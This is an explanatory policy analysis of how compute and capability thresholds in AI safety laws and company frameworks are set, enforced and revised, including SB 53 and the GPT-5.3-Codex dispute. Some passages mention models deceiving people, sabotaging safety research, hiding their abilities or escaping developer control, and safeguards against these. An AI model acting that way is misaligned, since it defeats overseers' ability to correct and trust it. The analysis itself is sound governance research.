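Lowering the threshold indefinitely would not work either. *The Closing Window* notes that if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulating compute would probably become infeasible.

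### Who can change the number

The EU has the strongest updating powers. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The EU can also correct mistakes about individual models without changing the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on criteria such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

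The European Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had not committed to an update, although it expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

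California considered similar powers but did not adopt them. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have had a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents, along with an increase in the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

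Only an annual review remains. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and only the legislature can act on its advice. The department must consider similar definitions elsewhere, comments from interested groups, and whether a company can determine early, simply and verifiably to outsiders that the law applies to it. Compute and revenue meet those last three criteria better than capability tests do. The department collected comments until June 1, 2026, and the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page showed no report filed as of August.

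In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on at least four changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a "kill switch" and independent auditors inside laboratories (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). None of these changes concerned the compute threshold.

If only a legislature can amend a threshold, elected representatives have to vote openly to let a company out of the rules, and companies know what to expect until they do. But a legislature may need a year or more to pass a bill, and the largest training runs could grow fivefold in that time. The American executive order shows the opposite risk of rules changing too quickly, since one president could set its threshold without Congress and the next could abolish it in a day.

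### What could replace compute

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". California Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that small, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

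Laws could instead regulate models by what they can do. A capability threshold would cover a capable model that was distilled or that reasons for a long time, and exclude a large but harmless one. But someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it, and the results are often inconclusive. A company might also escape regulation because it tested its models poorly. Even the EU, which defines its legal category by capabilities, presumes that a model has them if it was trained with enough compute.

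Legislators can also regulate developers by their size. Michigan's HB 4668 would set no compute threshold and would instead cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on AI and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easy to audit, and a company cannot avoid the law by moving computation from training to answering queries. The bill would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet, which California's revenue test would miss. Neither test would cover a small group that copied a dangerous model cheaply. Dollar limits also go out of date as budgets grow, though a limit on the whole company's spending probably lasts longer than a limit on one training run.

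California has two newer proposals that rely less on a fixed number. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that would let it set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A bill introduced in December would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A rule for the top five never covers too many companies, but someone has to rank them by speed, and METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly even with inside access.

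The best defense of compute thresholds is that they only decide which developers have to be examined. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that thresholds keep rules narrow and proportionate, while accepting that the numbers will need updating. On this view, a threshold rules out models trained with less compute and marks the rest for a closer look. If a harmless model is included, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the regulator has to spend some time on it.

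That defense works well for models above the threshold, particularly where the duties are as light as California's, which are mainly to publish and follow a safety policy and to report incidents. It fails for a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody has to examine it. The EU could designate such a model once someone noticed it. California would need a new law, or would have to rely on the developer being large enough to have trained another model above 10^26 operations.

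## Can a company legally rewrite its own thresholds?

In California, a company generally can rewrite its own thresholds. The state's SB 53 covers developers based on their compute and revenue, but it sets no capability thresholds. Each large developer must write its own thresholds, publish them and follow them. It may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe this approach as "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute written in 2023 might well have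 named autonomous replication as a threshold, but by April 2025 the three leading companies had all dropped it as a full threshold. The weakness of this approach is that companies write the rules they have to obey.

### What SB 53 requires

The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. It must also describe which safeguards follow from that assessment, and how the developer reviews them before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The law does not prescribe any particular threshold, test or safeguard.

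These thresholds need to cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that only assists a human hacker does not clearly fit this definition. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a developer could probably leave its AI research threshold out of the legal document.

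The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, no official has to approve it, and nothing in the text forbids a developer from making a threshold harder to reach.

A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group cannot enforce a framework itself. The maximum is small for companies the size of OpenAI, which was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). That is 30,000 times the largest penalty for one violation.

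### Breaking a threshold or changing it first

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model above a biological threshold without a specific safeguard. On June 1, its tests show that a new model is above the threshold, but the safeguard isn't ready. If the company releases the model anyway on June 3, it violates its framework, and the Attorney General can sue. If it instead redefines the threshold on June 2 so that the model falls below it, the June 3 release appears to comply with the framework then in force. The company would have until July 2 to publish the new wording and its reasons, and by then customers would have had the model for four weeks.

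No court appears to have tested this reading. The Attorney General could argue that a published framework binds the company until it publishes another one. Other provisions make an unannounced change risky. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

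A developer can also set stricter rules for itself. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer will revise it. If the developer promised in its framework to get an outside review of every change, skipping a review would violate the framework.

Letting companies change their frameworks also has benefits, because they can make them stricter. In 2025, OpenAI made its Critical cyber threshold easier to reach, which a law freezing the old wording would have prevented.

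### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers.

Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states. An audit lets outsiders check whether a company followed its framework, but if auditors check only that, a company with weak thresholds can still pass. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluators to assess the risks themselves every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI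 Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The European Union's Code of Practice calls for more precision, in the form of measurable risk tiers. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. One document can serve both Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European code and also on California's SB 53.

OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both, and the framework shows how much the word "measurable" can leave to a company's judgment. OpenAI describes three tiers for cyberattack, and the upper two closely match High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. It decides whether a model has reached a tier through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, as it does under the Preparedness Framework. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

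| Rule | Who writes the thresholds | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Attorney General can sue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | State can impose fines | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, as measurable tiers | European Commission | Voluntary; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |

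### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, writing that it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards", but had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

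The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the safeguards it said were missing were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If OpenAI's framework required them, the company broke its framework and possibly the law by releasing the model.

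OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had put that phrase in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework itself was "ambiguous" and said it intended the report to clarify the framework.

Each side can find some support in the framework. Its rules for High cyber models call for protections against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. For research categories, however, the rules call for a report on such protections when a model has both High capability and long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

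Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Its compliance with the law therefore depended partly on an ability that it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. OpenAI relied instead on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

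SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if its clarification materially changed the framework, but nothing further if it only explained what the framework already meant. The law does not define the difference between explaining a framework and modifying it, and a company with an ambiguous framework has an obvious reason to call its preferred reading an explanation.

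OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to be public. The Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a pattern in which companies fail to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The case is weaker evidence for that pattern than a clear breach would be, because the wording was disputed, but it does suggest that vague drafting protects a company. Singer, Bateman and colleagues want California to settle, among other questions, how detailed frameworks should be.

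### Why companies keep two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In its announcement, the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

Separating a company's voluntary policy from its legally enforceable one has a practical purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, which is far more than 50 deaths. A company may also promise more in a document that cannot lead to a fine. If every ambitious goal became enforceable, its lawyers would have good reason to remove those it might miss.

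But because the compliance framework is a separate document, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically violate California's SB 53. The law's penalty for failing to follow a framework and its rule on changes both apply to the compliance framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy and published its reasons, but SB 53 required a justification only if the company also materially changed its compliance framework.

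The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers any statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it, the Attorney General might still have a case.

Anthropic's compliance framework is broader in some respects than version 3 of its voluntary policy, which omits cyberattack and radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The word "quietly" is accurate, because a company can still abandon its commitments openly under the law.

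In its allegation, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the legally binding text. OpenAI (2026) later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026, which it names as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies mainly to released models, and only in some cases to internal ones. Its safeguards section rules out releasing a model with unacceptable risk but has no equivalent of the promise to halt development at Critical.

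Whether OpenAI should have halted Astra's development in August depends on the Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the legal document, so even a clear breach might have had no legal consequence in California. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework without following SB 53's rule on changes, unless it makes a material change to the legal document too.

### Do statements to investors add liability?

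Securities laws protect buyers of shares rather than the public. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the registration statement for Anthropic's planned share sale contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. The company announced in this filing in November that it had met its AI research threshold.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue if the registration statement was materially untrue or misleading when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Many investors could sue over the same statement, so the damages could far exceed California's $1 million.

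However, a judgment that a company has or hasn't crossed a threshold is largely an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. Evidence that Anthropic didn't disclose could therefore matter more in court than whether its acceleration was 1.9 or 2.1 times.

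Securities law gives a company a reason to describe its thresholds accurately, but doesn't require the company to act on them. If Anthropic truthfully told investors that it had crossed a threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate, the investors would have little basis to sue.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu says it formalizes self-regulation.

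*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Developers should have internal controls that track what their models can do in areas such as biology, check those models' alignment and block them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an external auditor should verify that they work, and an independent board committee should oversee the team and any fixes.

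In Deutscher's account, the accord calls for tracking capabilities but sets no level at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Each company remains responsible for its own technology, so it would decide when a model had become too dangerous. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually include shared thresholds. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

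### Who would decide under a federal law?

Two federal proposals would give outsiders a larger role. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and on October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Both would require third-party evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that such auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

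Anthropic's draft sets a threshold for government action based on expected harm rather than capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

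The department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court to do so, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. According to Hashim, Calvin objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

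A court could protect a company from an arbitrary or politically motivated order. But the dangers are often uncertain, so "imminent" is a hard standard to meet. The inconclusive evidence that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 would probably not convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

The draft also asks for less than Anthropic had recommended four months earlier. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments have legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In the same proposal, it argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft did not include everything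 the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws.

That wording matters because both federal proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and could therefore end the state duty to follow a published framework. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

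In November, Amodei outlined a more demanding law that would include embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit would be a legal threshold for automated AI research. Enforcing it would require measuring the speed, which METR found hard to do even inside Anthropic.

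## Did the revisions weaken the commitments or correct them?

The law rarely stops a company from rewriting its thresholds, so it matters whether the rewrites are improvements. A revision weakens a commitment if it moves the trigger later, requires less of the company once the trigger is reached, or leaves more to the company's judgment. It corrects a commitment if the old text addressed the wrong threat or required something nobody could do, and some revisions do both.

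| Change | Does it loosen the commitment? | Does it correct a defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces fixed tests with an affirmative case (October 2024) | Yes: more judgment, though the company must now show that a model is safe | Yes: fixed tests went out of date |
| Anthropic stops using autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 (October 2024) | Yes: less required | Probably: the trigger was a stopgap |
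| OpenAI drops persuasion (April 2025) | Yes: no trigger left | Doubtful: nobody showed that the threat was wrong |
| OpenAI changes "all" software to "many" systems for Critical cyber capability (April 2025) | No: the trigger comes sooner | Yes: a model could be very dangerous without breaking into everything |
| OpenAI raises the Critical level for AI research from full autonomy to better-than-human research or a fivefold speedup (April 2025) | Yes: later trigger | Not clearly |
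| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Yes: less required | Partly: the old standard may have been out of reach |
| Anthropic removes its promise to pause (February 2026) | Yes: less required | Disputed |
| Anthropic rewords its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (May 2026) | Yes: later trigger | Plausibly: it now tracks the scarce expertise that holds attackers back |

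Seven of these eight changes loosened a commitment, though in most of those seven the original commitment also had a plausible defect to fix. The table leaves out what companies added, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviews. Those additions help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they don't oblige it to do more when a model reaches a threshold.

A trigger can appear to move because a company has changed how it counts normal progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the pace of AI progress would have doubled if effective compute grew about 1,000-fold in a year. Anthropic's July 2026 example uses 81-fold growth, but most of the apparent change comes from what Anthropic counted. The older figure multiplies yearly gains of 4.2 times from computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after training.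 That gives about 35, which Anthropic squared to get two years of progress. Without the third factor, the result would be about 140, much closer to 81.

### Judgment in place of fixed rules

Critics objected largely to the freedom that the earlier revisions gave companies. In a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic of version 2.0 complained that employees would design and run tests "on the fly". A defender replied that version 1.0 had neither specified any test in full detail nor suggested that Anthropic would design its tests before a training run. But it did set a pass mark for autonomous replication.

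In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's new rules for releasing dangerous models a "rather large retreat". He also thought they changed little in practice, because the old rules already let OpenAI lower a model's rating by adding safeguards. His deeper objection was that OpenAI now tracks only dangers it can name and measure. The 2023 framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", but OpenAI would now have to revise the framework after such a danger became known. He also objected to treating the harm from persuasion as reversible, because people a model has persuaded may not want to reverse it.

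Mowshowitz thought OpenAI could recognize Critical self-improvement much too late. By his count, if the company waited for a fivefold speedup to last several months, at least three generations of models would go by before it could be sure. But OpenAI intends the speedup only as a lagging indicator and would treat better-than-human research as an earlier sign.

OpenAI defended the revision by saying that its models had been safe until then because of their limitations, and that it would soon have to rely on safeguards instead. This is a good reason to write rules for judging safeguards, but it does not explain why the Critical level for AI research had to rise.

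### Could Anthropic have kept its promise to pause?

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest defense of Anthropic's February revision, which he led after pushing for it for about a year. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state attackers once its models reached the higher thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. He thinks the ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks worked better because it was ambitious but achievable.

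This argument shows that the security was out of reach, but Anthropic could still have kept its commitment. Under version 2.2, it would pause training if it could not meet the ASL-3 security standard, and it would tell staff in advance that this might happen. A company can always pause, so version 3 corrects a defect only if a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little good.

Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause by Anthropic could easily have done harm. Some companies not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity, and it would probably have helped them raise money and hire. Since Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, the pause might have looked like a false alarm. He also thinks a company's call for everyone to slow down is more credible if the company looks able to win the race. He does not rule out a unilateral pause and has a private document on what might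 justify one, but he doubts that anyone could define those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in them.

The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and the evidence of danger is weak. Both conditions can change, and Anthropic gave up the general promise before the situation it feared had arisen. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it has a clear lead and a highly capable model, so it accepts that it can sometimes make sense for one company to pause alone.

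Critics also dispute how much of the political climate was outside Anthropic's control. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that developers should help create the will for regulation by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender replied that the new policy does press for regulation by disclosing risks, describing what the whole industry would need to do and inviting outside review. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, accept the collective action argument but think it obliges Anthropic to push harder for strong rules. The company's record since then is mixed. In June it called for powers to block dangerous models, but it then circulated a weaker draft bill.

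Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could formally keep the promise but use its competitor clause to go ahead anyway, which would tempt it to play down its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow.

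Their own suggestions show that Anthropic could have dropped the promise and still committed to more than it did. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. Neither commitment would have depended on what rivals did.

### Was it a promise in the first place?

Karnofsky says that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and that he thought of the original as a first version. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its ability to change course later, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

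Several critics say the company gave that impression deliberately and gained from it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks this made it more socially acceptable to work there. Ruben Bloom sees a pattern in the company's reassurances. In 2022, Anthropic employees told Bloom not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, the policy became the new reason not to worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said he had never put any faith in the policy.

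Mowshowitz reproduces written comments in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the company had committed to them. After the revision, Hubinger replied that the comments had been about where the lines were, not whether Anthropic might later move them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

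In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter whom Mowshowitz identifies as aysja argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure itself. Some had chosen careers on that basis. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He pointed out that he had discussed escape clauses in his essays and had looked to regulation, rather than voluntary pauses, to reduce risk. Another commenter noted that Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay also described the commitments as including delay "if needed".

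Anthropic's policy allowed revisions, so the company did not violate its text by changing it. But Anthropic opened version 2.2 by calling the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably take that to mean more than a plan the company would follow until it changed its mind. Karnofsky objects that "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe a process that took him a year. But a slow internal process protects outsiders only if someone involved represents their interests.

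The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz thinks that admitting the change openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later would have. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both still want the company to lose trust over the change, because promises would otherwise mean little. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening.

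### What the timing shows

Several revisions came close to a moment when the old wording might have mattered.

| Revision | Nearby event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI replaces its framework, April 15, 2025 | It releases o3 | Shortly before |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 14, 2025 | It activates ASL-3, May 22 | 8 days before |
| Anthropic drops its lower AI research threshold, February 24, 2026 | It finds it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 has crossed that threshold, February 10 | 14 days after |
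| Anthropic rewords its AI research threshold, July 8, 2026 | METR later judges that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by July 15 | 7 days before |

The insider amendment looks the most suspicious. Anthropic said that the threats behind ASL-3 did not depend on theft by insiders. Karnofsky also describes a practical problem, which is that people disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. One of the main new security measures limited outbound traffic, which *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes as a way to prevent theft of the entire model. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard even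 without such limits.

The amendment therefore settled a disagreement in favor of the easier reading just before the standard applied. Anthropic counts as "sophisticated" any insider with lasting access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. If many employees fit that description, the exclusion is large. It could also weaken protection against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have failed the earlier standard.

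OpenAI's timing is much weaker evidence. OpenAI said in the new framework that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, with or without safeguards. It did not treat a model as High until July 2025, so there is no sign that o3 avoided a restriction because of the revision.

The February 2026 revision can't have begun as a reaction to Opus 4.6, since Karnofsky had started pushing for it a year earlier. He also wanted to avoid changing the policy at the last moment, which he thought would send a worse signal to other companies. Anthropic likewise said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. That explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the lower research threshold was no longer distant. Anthropic removed that threshold just as its evidence that models were below it was getting weaker.

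Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the July rewording did not help it avoid that finding. This supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company will report its risks more honestly when the consequences are less drastic. A critic could answer that the announcement was easy to make because the threshold no longer required a pause.

The timing of a revision alone cannot show a company's motive. Staff examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections also tend to come just before a deadline. If the first drafts were deliberately cautious, honest corrections will usually loosen them. Dated internal assessments of whether a model or safeguard met the old wording would be much better evidence, but companies have not published them for these cases.

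### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer respond to rivals without rewriting its whole policy. Anthropic's became broader over time. In 2023, as Williams and Freund explain, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, where another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

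Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Version 3 starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if it has a clear lead or if all the relevant rivals can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to put in place, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

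The marginal risk clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework has stricter conditions than Anthropic's old clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI therefore cannot lower its safeguards to the other developer's level, but it could still weaken them a great deal if the other developer has almost none.

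Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its clause. OpenAI did not mention its clause in its announcements about Astra, and Anthropic replaced its own without using it. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, but thought staff could not work well with two incompatible plans. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. Other developers might instead have learned that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient.

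METR's original version of the clause would have required a company to declare that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated how clearly tests would reveal the danger. But by rewriting its policy, Anthropic gained much of the freedom the clause offered without having to make that declaration. Its Risk Reports must still acknowledge significant risks.

### Cheap to make, costly to keep

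All these disputes involve the problem economists call time inconsistency, in which a plan that was sensible when it was made is no longer attractive when it is time to carry it out.

Suppose a company promises in 2023 to pause for six months if it ever builds a model that is too dangerous. It puts the chance of this at 10% and the cost of a pause at $1 billion, so the expected cost of the promise is $100 million. If the promise attracts employees and goodwill worth $200 million, it is worth making. Three years later, the company has grown, the dangerous model exists, and a pause would cost $10 billion. The company has already received most of the benefit. Unless it cares enough about the danger itself, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would do about $10 billion of damage to its reputation or legal position.

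A company can escape such a promise by breaking it, by changing it first, or by denying that its condition has been met. The last is the hardest for outsiders to notice. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. But he had a large stake in the outcome. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through marriage, stood to become very rich when the company went public.

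Critics want companies to face stronger consequences for breaking promises, so that they keep more of them. Williams and Freund note that the old promise to pause created such consequences to some extent, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. The reaction will probably be weaker if a company acknowledges a high risk in a Risk Report and still justifies release.

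Karnofsky warns that judging companies harshly for loosening their commitments also discourages them from making ambitious ones. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonorable. This is a real drawback, but part of it may be acceptable, because the promises a company would leave out if it expected to be held to them are the ones people have least reason to rely on.

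Davidad, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps toward an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and described the revision as a search for the firm commitments that would have the most effect. Habryka objected that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

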